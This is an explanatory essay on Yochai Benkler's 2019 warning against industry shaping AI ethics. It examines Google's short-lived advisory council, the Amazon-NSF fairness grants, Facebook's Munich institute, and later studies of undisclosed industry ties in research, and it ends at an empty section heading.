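# Yochai Benkler's 2019 warning against letting industry write the rules for AI

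## What Benkler argued, and the Google ethics council that had just collapsed

In May 2019, Yochai Benkler, a law professor at Harvard, published a comment in *Nature* titled "Don't let industry write the rules for AI". He argued that large technology companies had gained too much power over the research and moral debate through which society judges their AI systems. He wrote that governments should support independent research and make the companies share data with the researchers. The comment appeared during a boom in ethics statements. In the opening article of *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), a special issue of the *Journal of Social Computing*, Ben Green cites an analysis of 36 prominent documents on AI principles, of which two dated from 2014 and sixteen from 2018. Microsoft, Google and IBM had all published principles. Several companies had also added ethics teams or advisory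 boards, though Green points out that the boards could not veto projects.

Benkler was born in Israel in 1964 and joined Harvard Law School in 2007. He co-directs its Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society. His best-known book, *The Wealth of Networks* (2006), is about people who produce information together without a market directing them, such as Wikipedia's volunteers.

In *Nature*, Benkler cited, among other cases, an advisory council that Google had announced and abolished within nine days that spring. AIwire, in *NSF Gets Pushback on AI Ethics Research*, also reported his objections to Facebook's funding of an AI ethics centre at the Technical University of Munich and to a research programme on fairness that Amazon was funding jointly with the US National Science Foundation. The Google council needs some detail because it is easy to draw the wrong lesson from it.

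### The council that never met

Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, or ATEAC, on 26 March 2019. Kent Walker, the company's head of global affairs, set out the plan in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019). Eight outsiders would meet four times that year, starting in April, to discuss hard cases under the AI Principles, the ethical charter Google had published the previous June. Walker gave facial recognition and fairness in machine learning as examples. Google planned to publish a report summarising the discussions.

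Five of the council's eight members were academics. They were Alessandro Acquisti, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University who studies privacy; Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford; Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher then at the University of Bath; and two others who worked on mathematics and on language processing. The other three members were William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state; Dyan Gibbens, who ran a company that builds autonomous systems for the defence industry; and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

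Acquisti withdrew on 30 March, writing on Twitter that this was not "the right forum" for such work. Two days later, employees calling themselves Googlers Against Transphobia posted a petition for James's removal. They accused Google of valuing "proximity to power" above the wellbeing of trans people, other LGBTQ people and immigrants, as CNN reported in *Google employees demand removal of conservative member from AI-ethics council* (2019). By 5:30 pm US Eastern time that day, 855 employees and 143 other people had signed, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019). About 2,500 employees eventually signed; Elettra Bietti, a legal scholar writing in the same special issue as Green, puts the number at 2,556. Gibbens drew objections too, since thousands of Google staff had earlier protested against the company's work on drone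 imagery for the US military.

James saw the affair differently. She had taken the invitation as a sign that Google wanted to treat a wide range of views fairly. In *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible*, James (2019) accused the company of giving in to a "rage mob" and asked how it could expect conservatives to defend it against anti-business policies from the left. In asking this, she treated a seat on the council as part of a political relationship. MIT Technology Review had already speculated that Google chose James and Gibbens to appease its critics on the right, and noted that the company's chief executive met President Trump at about the time of the announcement. Neither her question nor the magazine's speculation proves what Google intended.

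On 4 April Walker added a note to the announcement, saying that the council "can't function as we wanted" in the current environment and that Google was ending it. Piper (2019) wrote in Vox, in *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*, that the board had lasted barely more than a week.

ATEAC had given no advice by then, so it is weak evidence for the suspicion that a company's chosen advisers tell it what it wants to hear. It is better evidence that the company decides whether such a body exists. The petitioners had asked for the removal of one member. Google could have removed her, kept her despite the criticism, or started again with a different list. It closed the council instead, and nothing in the published plan gave the members or the public any say in that. The episode does show that employees had some influence over the company, but a staff petition works as a check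 only when staff happen to be angry, and Google's staff don't answer to the public either.

Specialists who commented at the time mostly criticised ATEAC's design, raising problems that would have remained even if nobody had objected to its eight members. In MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*, Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, asked companies to publish their criteria for choosing members and to give boards real oversight authority. Sam Gregory of the human rights organisation Witness wanted a board that could say no to projects. Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University doubted that even a diverse group could change the course of product development by meeting four times a year. Piper, in a passage that Boing Boing reproduced in *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019), suggested that a better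 board would make specific public recommendations, and that Google would then have to say whether it had followed them, and why.

The outside ethics board at Axon, which sells equipment to police forces, lasted longer than Google's council and suggests that such advisers don't always approve whatever the industry wants. Bietti notes that it recognised the importance of public oversight of facial recognition. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) records that the board effectively ended in June 2022, after three years of work. Later that year, Axon announced a successor to cover a limited number of its products.

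### Bryson's defence

Not everyone welcomed ATEAC's closure. In *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*, a blog post from the weeks afterward, Bryson gave an insider's account of the plans for the first meeting. Google had drafted a policy on face recognition and wanted the council to spend a whole day trying to "stress test" it. Bryson planned to ask whether the policy covered only faces or also other signals from which software can learn about a person, such as posture, the sound of laughter or the way someone holds a pen on a tablet. The people Bryson had spoken to at Google seemed deeply worried about the technology.

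Bryson also thought that critics had misunderstood what kind of body ATEAC was. It was "not an ethics board", so its members did not all need to be ethicists, and Google never meant it to have executive control. Google had looked for people who knew things its own staff did not, who would speak bluntly, and who could still listen and change their minds. On this account, the quarrel over James destroyed something useful. Google presumably kept its policy, but without outsiders to test it, and Bryson believed that this would make everyone less safe, including the disadvantaged groups in whose name the petitioners had acted.

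This is a serious argument, and part of it holds despite Benkler's criticism. Companies make decisions about face recognition before any legislature does, and a policy that eight sceptical outsiders have spent a day criticising is probably better than one they have never seen. But it is hard to measure what was lost with the council, because its benefit depended entirely on Google's willingness to act on what it heard. Bryson had already become less confident of that willingness. In a tweet on 5 April, which Citi Newsroom carried as part of a BBC report, Bryson wrote of having assumed that Google must have some process for communicating or improving decisions, and conceded that "the people who called me naive were right".

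### Input and direction

Benkler called companies' input in shaping the future of AI "essential" at the start of the Berkman Klein Center's extract from *Don't let industry write the rules for AI*. But he objected to their power to frame both the research on how AI systems affect society and the way people evaluate those effects morally.

Benkler therefore argued that organisations working to make AI fair and beneficial should have public funding, submit their work to peer review and be open to civil society (campaign groups, charities and other associations outside government and business). The public should press for more spending on independent research, and should not hope that industry money will fill the gap "without corrupting the process". Governments should make companies share enough data to be held to account. AIwire quotes him suggesting that the data could be kept in protected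 databases, open to publicly funded researchers protected from outside pressure by suitable safeguards. He also wanted industry participation in policy panels to be "strictly limited". He thought the moment was favourable because growing mistrust of the large technology companies, especially among European regulators, gave governments some leverage.

Benkler made the same point to the magazine *Wired*. In a passage that the Berkman Klein Center quotes in *How Tech Companies Are Shaping the Rules Governing AI*, he said that government actors need to rediscover their purpose as an "indispensable counterweight to industry power". In his view, governments had neglected that role. Public money alone would not restore it if the public funder shared the industry's aims.

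The argument depends on the difference between giving input and setting direction. Suppose a city is deciding whether its police may use a face recognition system. An engineer from the company that makes it tells the city that the system makes more mistakes in poor light, and hands over the test results. The engineer has given input, which the city can use or ignore. Now suppose the company also pays for the study the city will rely on, and has the researchers study how to make the system equally accurate on black and white faces. They may answer that question honestly and well, but nobody has studied whether the police should have the system at all, and the city ends up debating how to fix it. The company has set the direction of the inquiry without saying anything false. Bietti uses a very similar case, and argues that moral inquiry loses most of its value when the inquirer may correct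 a biased algorithm but may not ask whether anyone should use it.

ATEAC failed this test because Google wrote the policy, chose the members and would have published the report, while the outsiders supplied comments. Benkler wanted public bodies to give direction, with companies commenting.

The line is harder to draw in practice than in the example. A regulator who does not understand a system has to rely on the company's account of what is feasible, and that account narrows the choices before anyone votes on them. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts, mostly in the United States, about how industry influences government. Agenda-setting came up most often, in 15 of the interviews, and the management of information came up in nine. Yet Wei and colleagues also hold that some industry participation is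 inevitable and desirable, since it gives regulators technical expertise and a view of what companies are doing. If they are right, the demand for data matters more in Benkler's list than the limit on seats, because researchers with their own access to the data can check what a company tells a panel, while merely having fewer company people on the panel may leave it less informed.

### Four terms that tend to run together

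Arguments about industry and AI often slide between self-governance, conflict of interest, ethics washing and regulatory capture. Each needs different evidence.

Self-governance means rules that a company or an industry sets for itself and can change or drop without breaking a law. ATEAC was a clear example. Self-governance is not disreputable in itself. *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (2025) defends voluntary rules as a way to fill gaps in a fast-moving field, at least for a time, and Bietti accepts them where a public agency would be unlikely to do better.

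A conflict of interest is a financial or working tie that could bias a researcher's or adviser's judgement, whether or not it does. Bias is much harder to establish than the tie itself, which anyone can look up. Green and Bietti, who are on Benkler's side, are a mild example. The special issue in which they criticise corporate ethics grew out of a working group at the Berkman Klein Center, which Benkler co-directs, and Bietti thanks him for his comments. These ties don't make either of them wrong, but they mean that their support for his argument is not wholly independent.

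Ethics washing means displaying ethical concern in order to put off regulation. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, made this charge about the group's guidelines. The charge is about purpose, so the existence of a company ethics board cannot prove it. The evidence on ATEAC is mixed. Google gave the council no powers, but by Bryson's account Google had a real policy ready for criticism. Bietti warns of the opposite mistake, "ethics bashing", in which people dismiss moral argument altogether because companies have misused the word "ethics".

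Regulatory capture is industry influence that makes public policy serve the regulated companies at the public's expense. Wei and colleagues use the term only when a policy outcome is against the public interest and industry influence brought it about. A private council cannot meet that definition by itself, and neither can lobbying that fails or leads to a good law. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) attributes the tendency toward capture to an industry having more resources than the scattered public and caring more about each rule. Fast innovation, regulators who know less than the companies, and the concentration of resources in a few firms make the problem worse in AI. Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 did not think that industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried about its influence. They mainly feared weak rules or none,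 and one outcome they named was the government leaving the field to self-regulation.

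## Whether research can be independent of the company that pays for it

Benkler demanded public funding without setting out his argument for it step by step. The reconstruction below uses his ideas, but the steps and wording are not his.

1. Society needs knowledge about the harms of AI that does not depend on the companies selling it.
2. A company that funds research can steer a field without choosing the projects or editing the results.
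3. The usual safeguards, such as independent peer review and promises of academic freedom, do not prevent this.
4. Research of this kind should therefore have public funding.

Benkler criticised two arrangements with very different safeguards, which makes them good tests of whether company-funded research can be independent. Amazon shared the cost of a programme on fairness in AI with the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of computer science at American universities. Facebook gave $7.5 million for an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich.

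### Why outsiders have to check

Amazon's facial recognition software, Rekognition, shows why customers such as police forces need research from outside the company. Deborah Raji of the University of Toronto and Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab found that it was worse than IBM's and Microsoft's products at identifying gender in female and darker-skinned faces. Amazon disputed their method and said they had not tested a more recent version. Buolamwini replied that the company's claims to be free of bias rested on internal evaluations, according to *Amazon’s Role in AI Fairness Research Raises Eyebrows*, a Seattle Times report reprinted by Government Technology.

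It is fair to object that a finding is not false because of who paid for it. If Amazon had paid for the Rekognition tests, the software would have made the same mistakes on the same photographs, and anyone who rejects a paper because of its funding statement alone is reasoning badly. But legislators and journalists can rarely repeat an experiment, so they have to decide how far to trust it, and they cannot weigh a study that nobody carried out. Company funding therefore gives them reason to examine a result more closely and to want some studies with other sponsors.

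Another objection is that no researcher is neutral. Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023), in *Collaboration or Corporate Capture*, report that philosophers of science largely consider value-free research unrealistic. They add that some biases do more damage than others, citing sponsorship bias, which leads researchers to support dubious claims with too little evidence. Benkler's argument is consistent with both points, since it requires only enough researchers whose biases don't all come from the same few companies.

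### Steering without interfering

In *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021), Green supports the second step by arguing that even if funding does not directly change what individual scholars write, it lets companies amplify some voices and conversations at the expense of others. Abdalla and Abdalla go further in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), arguing that academics who need grants will feel pressure to change their work to suit large technology companies. Proving this stronger claim would require evidence that researchers altered their work. Green's claim could be true even if every researcher were honest, since a company can fund people whose views or methods already suit it.

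Defenders of industry funding can argue that it often seems to help research. Aitken and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Gulbrandsen and Smeby, who found that academics with industry funding published more and that the funding let them take up more novel and interesting topics. They also cite the philosopher Torsten Wilholt's argument that applied research is no less sound than theory. But companies may prefer to fund people who are already productive, so the difference in publication rates doesn't show that funding raises output. Even if it does, that would not answer Green's point, because productive researchers may still be working mostly on questions that suit their funders.

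### Amazon and the National Science Foundation

Amazon and NSF each committed $10 million over three years. In its first call for proposals, NSF (2019) offered $7.6 million for six to nine projects, with grants of $750,000 to $1.25 million lasting up to three years.

Under the rules, NSF ran the peer review and chose the projects. Amazon could not take part in the review or observe it. The company did not see the proposals and received only summary figures, such as the number submitted and the number in each rating category. After choosing the winners, NSF gave Amazon their names and budgets so that the company could pay its share through its own contracts or gifts. Amazon's researchers could advise a project if the academics running it agreed, but the academics were free to ignore the advice.

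NSF repeated several of these protections in a reply to Benkler that it emailed to AIwire. It said the awards would support "fundamental, pre-competitive research", meaning work done before companies start competing over products. The results would be open, and NSF expected them to include free software tools, public datasets and widely accessible publications. Researchers were not to give Amazon anything they did not intend to share widely. NSF also defended such partnerships in general, writing that they introduce university researchers to practical problems and help published results reach the market.

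These rules are a good answer to the charge that Amazon could interfere, because the company could not reject a critical proposal and would have struggled to suppress an embarrassing result. They are a much weaker answer to Benkler's larger complaint, which was about who frames the research. In its call for proposals, NSF promised that the funded projects would "enable broadened acceptance of AI systems". It asked for "computational research", required every project to show computational innovation, and expected the lead researcher to be an expert in computer science. These conditions narrowed the field before review began. A sociologist who wanted to find out whether a city should automate its welfare decisions at all could have joined a team, but would have had trouble leading one.

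It is unclear whether Amazon influenced that wording. NSF may have wanted wider acceptance of AI for its own reasons. The call was also fairly broad within its technical limits. Its list of topics was open-ended and included proofs that some definitions of fairness contradict one another, an uncomfortable subject for a company selling fair AI.

Nicholas Weber of the University of Washington, who studies research funding, told the Seattle Times that researchers who avoid corporate money to prevent conflicts of interest might not apply, even though the programme otherwise suited their subject. The research would then lack the people most worried about company influence, without Amazon having rejected any of them. Weber also said that Amazon would learn who had applied, but under NSF's rules it was to receive only the winners' names. Amazon did benefit from the programme by receiving a royalty-free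 licence to technology developed with the funding, as the federal government did, and by hosting one of the two yearly meetings that every funded team had to attend. NSF's call also directed researchers to Amazon's own grants, which Weber described as "completely bizarre and novel".

His colleague Bill Howe was more enthusiastic. To him this was the first funding expressly for fairness in AI, and it was long overdue.

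The awards give little sign that anyone kept awkward subjects out. According to Brookings' *How the National Science Foundation is taking on fairness in AI*, the programme funded 21 projects in its first two years. In one, researchers asked people how an algorithm for bail decisions should treat two racial groups. Respondents slightly preferred an algorithm that wrongly kept people in jail at the same rate in both groups to one that was equally accurate for both. Another team worked on crowdsourced audits, in which many users pool records of how an online system has treated them to detect discrimination that none could see alone. Someone could use such a tool to audit Amazon's shop. NSF (2022) then announced a last round worth up to $9.5 million, with 13 awards listed, including projects on risk scores in juvenile justice and on fair auctions, pricing and marketing. NSF has since archived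 the programme. One of its directors told Brookings that the subject would move into the agency's general computer science work.

Brookings saw no reason to think that Amazon's money had compromised NSF's independence, and none of the grant winners it contacted had concerns about the selection. Brookings discloses that both NSF and Amazon donate to it. A more important limitation is that winners can say whether the process treated them fairly but are unlikely to know which proposals were never written. Most of the projects Brookings describes try to measure, explain or reduce unfairness in AI systems and the decisions they inform, as the call for proposals invited. Determining how much Amazon influenced that focus would require knowing what NSF would have funded alone. Aitken and colleagues argue more generally that without such a comparison, or proof of intent, it is extremely hard to tell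 corporate capture from a collaboration that benefits both sides.

So the third step of the argument is only partly right about this programme. The safeguards protected the selection and the results but not the writing of the call, where most of the steering would have happened if there was any.

### Facebook and the Munich institute

Facebook's arrangement in Munich was looser than Amazon's with NSF, which did not let Amazon see proposals. Facebook announced an "initial" grant of $7.5 million over five years in January 2019. In *Facebook and the Technical University of Munich Announce New Independent TUM Institute*, Quiñonero Candela wrote that the institute would be independent and would look for other funders, but also that Facebook looked forward to offering "an industry perspective on academic research proposals".

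Christoph Lütge, the professor of business ethics who led the institute, defended the gift in Times Higher Education's *Facebook-funded AI ethics institute faces independence questions* (2019). He said he had statements in writing that left the institute "entirely free" to choose its research, and that he would not have gone ahead without them. No Facebook employee would sit on the advisory board. The money would pay for doctoral and postdoctoral researchers on temporary contracts, not for permanent professors, so the institute would be under less pressure to win another grant and have less reason to avoid antagonising Facebook.

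His point about temporary staff is sensible for the institute, because an institute without permanent salaries to cover can afford to lose a sponsor. It is less reassuring about the staff, because someone on a short contract will soon need another job, and large technology companies employ many people who know about AI.

Lütge also thought it acceptable for a company to fund research partly for the sake of its reputation, provided that the research made algorithms fairer or safer for many people. *Warum Facebook ein Institut für Ethik in München finanziert*, an article on the German news site Netzpolitik, describes the gift as successful marketing, while Lütge calls it a "win-win situation". Both descriptions could be accurate. But Facebook could benefit from the publicity as soon as it announced the gift, before the institute had found anything out, so the benefit to its reputation gave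 it no reason to act on the findings. Lütge seems to have seen this problem, since he warned that Facebook could not just hand over the money and carry on as before.

Other specialists did not reject such funding. Raja Chatila, who directed a robotics institute in Paris, called it "quite legitimate and positive" for industry to invest in ethics research, but said that the money should not absolve companies of their responsibilities. Virginia Dignum of Delft University of Technology told universities to be alert to ethics washing, but stressed that she knew too little about the Munich institute to judge it.

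In DWIH New York's *An Interview with Christoph Lütge*, Lütge said that regulation "should be approached with caution" and that he preferred to start with ethical guidelines, a position that would suit a company facing new laws. But in the same interview he defended the EU's data protection law, which restricts what companies like Facebook can do with personal information, as a possible model for other regions. He could hold both views without being paid to, so it would also be too simple to treat him as Facebook's spokesman.

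Bavaria's science ministry told the state parliament in July 2019 that Facebook could have no influence of any kind on the institute. In the same answer, which appears in the Bayerischer Landtag's *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 16./17./18. Juli 2019* (2019), the ministry admitted that it did not have the exact text of the contract. It was relying on the university, TUM, which had announced that Facebook was giving the money "without further specifications".

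In the Deutscher Bundestag's *Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence an der TU München* (2019), the German federal government told members of the Left Party that money from business does not cast doubt on the independence of research. It added that the decision belonged to the university, and that the government had no information about the institute's aims or its agreement with Facebook.

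When the institute opened that October, it stressed that the gift came with no conditions or expectations, as Computable reported. In December the Süddeutsche Zeitung published an article about the agreement, after a gift letter and a separate research contract had apparently leaked. A week later Osgyan (2019), a Green member of the Bavarian parliament, asked the state government in *Kooperation zwischen der Technischen Universität München und Facebook* whether Facebook paid in instalments and could withhold the later ones without giving a reason. She also asked whether Facebook expected the university to appoint particular people, whether the university needed written permission to spend the money differently, and whether the research contract obliged it to work exclusively with Facebook on virtual and augmented reality. Her questions don't establish that any of this was true, but press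 accounts of the leak describe the same payment terms. According to those accounts, the agreement also required Lütge to be the director unless Facebook approved someone else in writing.

If those accounts are right, the claim that there were no conditions was wrong, though Lütge's statement that he could choose any topic may still have been true. Suppose that in its second year the institute publishes a study showing that Facebook's news feed harms its users. The agreement doesn't forbid the study, but Facebook then withholds the next instalment without explanation, and nobody outside the company can tell whether the study was the reason. A director who knows this could happen has to consider it before choosing the study, even if Facebook never intends to do it. Nothing in these accounts suggests that Facebook ever withheld money in this way.

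The Munich case therefore supports the third step more strongly than the Amazon programme does, though mainly because its safeguards were poor. A university can insist on receiving the whole sum at the start, appoint its own director and publish the contract. Osgyan pointed out that the university's own fundraising code provided for a ten-year term, while Facebook had promised five. Better terms would have removed most of the threat, but Facebook would still have chosen which subject to pay for.

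### Whether public money solves the problem

In both cases, the governments' own aims were close to the companies'. NSF told Benkler that its programme with Amazon was about "ensuring American leadership in science and engineering research". When the Left Party asked whether Facebook's institute was a suitable way to build trust in AI, the German government answered that acceptance and trust were among the goals of its national AI strategy. A public funder that wants people to accept AI may be no more receptive than Amazon to a study concluding that they should refuse it.

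Outsiders have more ways to challenge a public body than a company. NSF published its call, so anyone can read the sentence about "broadened acceptance" and object to it. Osgyan could question a ministry in parliament but had no such right over Facebook. But this advantage depends on someone in government taking the trouble to find out the facts. The July answer gave parliament a firm assurance about a contract that the ministry did not have.

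One argument for taking company money, made by Brookings, is that companies may pay more attention to research they have helped to fund. Brookings mentions that Amazon's cloud service had adopted a measure of fairness developed by Sandra Wachter of Oxford and her co-authors. But a company can use published work whoever paid for it. In the American case, the money would not have been hard to replace. Amazon's share came to roughly $3.3 million a year, while Congress approved $868 million for NSF's spending on AI in 2021. The NSF figure covers many applications of AI in other fields, but Amazon's share was still equal to only about two or three per cent of Brookings' rough estimate of $100 million to $150 million for fundamental AI research.

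The argument justifies keeping enough public money free of corporate partners to pay for research on questions that companies would rather not ask. It does not justify a ban on industry money, since the Amazon programme paid for useful work that the company could not control. NSF could have offered some funding free of Amazon within the programme. The two already paid the researchers through separate agreements, so NSF could have let winners decline Amazon's half and covered the difference. Weber's reluctant colleagues would then have had a reason to apply.

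## What studies since 2019 show about industry ties in research

The Amazon programme and the Munich institute show how company money can work, but two cases can't show how much of it there is. Since 2019, several groups of researchers have tried to count ties between researchers and industry. Their figures bear on three questions: how common the ties are, whether researchers declare them, and whether they change what researchers study or find. Readers can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another, and the last question is much the hardest to answer.

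### How common the ties are

For *The Grey Hoodie Project*, whose final version appeared in 2021, Abdalla and Abdalla searched the websites and CVs of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They found 49 who had published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI since 2015, and could determine the funding of 33. Nineteen of the 33 had received a grant or award directly from a large technology company. Thirty-two had some financial link, counting doctoral funding, internships and past jobs.

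The 97 per cent figure (32 of 33 professors) leaves out 16 professors who had published too little about their funding to classify. Depending on how many of those 16 had company ties, the share with direct funding could be anywhere from 39 to 71 per cent, rather than 58, and the share with a link of any kind could be anywhere from 65 to 98 per cent. Abdalla and Abdalla also warn against generalising from the four universities, which are all elite institutions that attract a disproportionate share of funding and computing power.

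Their tables also cover all the AI professors at the four universities. Funding was known for 83 of them, and 48 of those, again 58 per cent, had direct company funding. By this measure, companies were funding AI research in general rather than singling out people who write about ethics. The ethicists worked in the same departments and applied to the same funders.

Estimates of industry ties in AI research depend on whether a study counts funding or authorship. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, searched the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten leading conferences for company funders. The share with industry money rose from 4 per cent in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022. Public and non-profit bodies funded about half of the papers. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research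 2000-2024*, counted papers with at least one company employee as an author. These made up 27.65 per cent of 58,687 papers on language processing, with a peak of 36 per cent in 2022. Under 3 per cent of the papers had only industry authors.

Aitken and colleagues found industry authors on 44 of 100 papers they sampled from a leading language-processing conference in 2022. But they give a figure of only 13.3 per cent for that year across the whole archive that Bosten and Kleinberg drew on. The two teams covered different venues and probably classified affiliations differently, so neither percentage means much without its definition.

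Aitken and colleagues also measured a dependence on companies that would never appear in a funding statement. Of the 100 papers they studied, 87 used a pre-trained model, meaning one already trained on a large body of text, and companies had produced nearly all of these models. A professor who has never taken a company's money may still be unable to publish without its software. The researchers do not treat this as proof of capture.

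### Whether researchers declare them

The most thorough check on disclosure concerns social media, not AI. For *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026), Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues collected 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and several of their sister journals. They searched public records for links between the 1,210 authors and four companies that own social media platforms: Meta, Google, Microsoft and X. An author had a disclosable tie if, within the three to five years that the journals' rules cover, they had received funding from one of these companies, worked there, or written a paper with one of its employees. A paper was counted as having industry ties if at least one of its authors had such a tie.

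| Evidence of a tie | Share of the 295 papers |
|---|---|
| A company employee among the authors | 8% |
| A competing-interests statement | 13% |
| Any sign in the paper, including the two above | 20% |
| A disclosable tie in public records | 49% |

Nearly three papers in ten therefore had ties that did not appear in the paper itself. Of the 227 papers that carried an express declaration of no competing interests, 42 per cent had a disclosable tie.

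This doesn't necessarily mean that anyone was hiding something. Collaboration was the most common kind of tie, ahead of funding, and a psychologist who wrote a paper with a Microsoft engineer four years ago may not think of it as a competing interest. A critic could fairly ask whether every such paper should be counted. Outsiders can't recheck the cases to settle this, because Bak-Coleman and colleagues have kept their data private to avoid identifying individuals. The count of funding ties, however, is probably too low. When the team compared editors' CVs with the public records, the records showed only 14 per cent of the years in which a company had funded those editors.

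Editors help decide what gets published. The team identified 80 academics who had handled 167 of the papers as editors. Editors with recent industry ties had handled 35 per cent of these, and none of the published articles mentioned the ties. Some editors with ties had also handled papers by their recent co-authors, which editors are supposed to avoid. The team found no case of this among editors without ties, though there were only about six such papers in total. Reviewers are usually anonymous, but journals had named 82, and about 30 per cent of them had disclosable ties.

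Bak-Coleman and colleagues used this information to estimate how many papers had a tie somewhere in their writing or review. An author or editor had a known tie in 194 papers. For each of the other 101, they assumed two anonymous reviewers, each as likely to have a tie as the named reviewers. If that likelihood is 30 per cent, the chance that neither reviewer has a tie is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent. About half of the 101 papers would then also have a tie, bringing the total to roughly 83 per cent of all the papers. The team's statistical model gave 80 per cent, with a plausible range from 74 to 85.

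Reviewers who let a journal print their names may not be typical, so the 80 per cent figure is much less reliable than the 49 per cent one. The 80 per cent figure also counts a reviewer who once wrote a paper with a Google employee the same as a lead author on a Meta grant. Bak-Coleman and colleagues conclude that at most one paper in five was independent of industry influence, but they measured ties rather than influence. They declared their own ties in detail, including West's part in a $50,000 Meta grant in 2018. Bak-Coleman is also affiliated with Benkler's Berkman Klein Center.

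AI researchers often face weaker disclosure rules. According to Bosten and Kleinberg, the association behind the main language-processing conferences does not require authors to declare conflicts of interest, although the same people would have to declare them when publishing in a journal. Readers can see that an author works for Google, but not that a professor consults for the company. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest adding a statement or a checkbox to the submission form.

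Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, give an example of unlisted industry ties from the debate over AI laws. Seventeen authors had argued in an article that policymakers should want strong evidence of a risk before adopting far-reaching rules. Five of them held company positions that the article did not list. They included a vice-president for AI research at Meta and founders of several AI firms. Since October 2024 the article has carried a note that some authors have unlisted affiliations, without specifying which ones. Casper and colleagues, who disagree with the article, think a policymaker might have read it very differently if it had listed the affiliations.

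Bak-Coleman has called on journals to audit all the social media research they have published and correct the record where authors broke the rules, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry*. Philosophers, whose work with industry has grown quickly, have petitioned their journals to require disclosure, according to UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures* (2026). Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher of science and one of Bak-Coleman's co-authors, helped start the petition.

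### Whether ties change the research

Bak-Coleman and colleagues grouped their 295 papers into five subjects by the sources they shared. Industry ties were about as common as expected in work on mental health, political behaviour and social networks. They were unusually common in work on why people share misinformation, much of which consists of experiments with false headlines, and unusually rare in work on platform dynamics, the subject most likely to reveal harm from the design of the platforms.

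This pattern is consistent with companies steering attention from their products to their users, but it is a correlation with other possible explanations. Company money may have drawn researchers towards studying misinformation, or companies may have picked people who already worked on it. Researchers who model how posts spread may also need less help from companies. The team couldn't tell whether ties make researchers prominent or the reverse. Papers with ties got about twice as much attention as the others in citations, news coverage and policy documents, but they may have had better data.

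None of this shows that ties changed anyone's findings. To test that, researchers would have to compare the conclusions of industry-funded and independent studies on similar questions, as they have in medicine and nutrition. Bosten and Kleinberg cite an analysis in which nutrition studies fully funded by industry were about seven times as likely as those with no industry funding to reach favourable rather than unfavourable conclusions. Neither they nor Bak-Coleman and colleagues made such a comparison for technology research.

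Funding can still skew a field's research in the way Green described. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes one way this happens, called industrial selection, in which a company picks researchers whose work already suits it and otherwise leaves them alone. Suppose 50 researchers study whether warning labels stop people from sharing lies, and another 50 study whether a platform's algorithm promotes the lies. The company gives grants to ten of the first group, with complete freedom to publish. Those ten run larger studies, get into better journals, win promotion and train students who work as they do. After ten years, researchers know a great deal about labels and not much about the algorithm, although every paper may be correct.

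Something similar happened in cardiology, where drug companies funded scientists whose methods tended to make drugs for irregular heartbeats look safe and effective. Many of these scientists became prominent because of that funding. In the 2026 data, the top tenth of authors accounted for 79 per cent of the years of company funding and collaboration, which is consistent with industrial selection but also with companies seeking out the best researchers. Better disclosure would help readers notice such a bias, but it would not produce the studies that were never done for lack of money.

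Companies have more direct control over research by their own staff, and can publish selectively. If a company tries twenty ways of reducing hate speech and reports only the three that seemed to work, each report may be accurate, but together they make the company's efforts look more effective than they were. Facebook employees published a study in which hate speech fell after the company banned several important accounts. But the bans came during a surge in hate speech in 2020, and hate speech later declined across all platforms, so some of the fall would probably have happened anyway. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook study of a measure that failed. They suspect that some measures did fail, which is plausible, but only the company's records could confirm it.

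The best-known dispute of this kind in AI is over Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team and left in December 2020 after a conflict over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that Google fired her for refusing to retract the paper, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. The paper was still published, in March 2021. Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research and to consult policy and public relations staff on certain subjects.

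Evidence of a company's intentions usually emerges only through leaks or lawsuits. In October 2026, documents from a lawsuit over harm to young users showed that Meta had set a goal to "get the academic community to disavow" Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who links social media to worsening mental health. According to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*, the company had also rejected internal proposals to study its effects on teenagers. In *It's now official, tech is the new tobacco*, O'Connor (2026) took the documents as confirming what she and her co-authors had argued.

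The unsealed notes are strong evidence about Meta's aims but weak evidence about Haidt's critics. The psychologist Candice Odgers had written a harsh review of his book, and after the news broke, a London newspaper seemed to hint that Meta was behind such criticism. Odgers (2026), in *No. I was not paid to critique the Anxious Generation*, replied that Meta does not fund her research and had never approached her to shape what she says. Heer (2026), in *Meta Executives Met to 'Get the Academic Community to Disavow' Jonathan Haidt*, found no direct reference to Odgers in the notes. A company looking for critics of Haidt could find sincere ones who had reached their views independently.

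### An election result that depends on the standard

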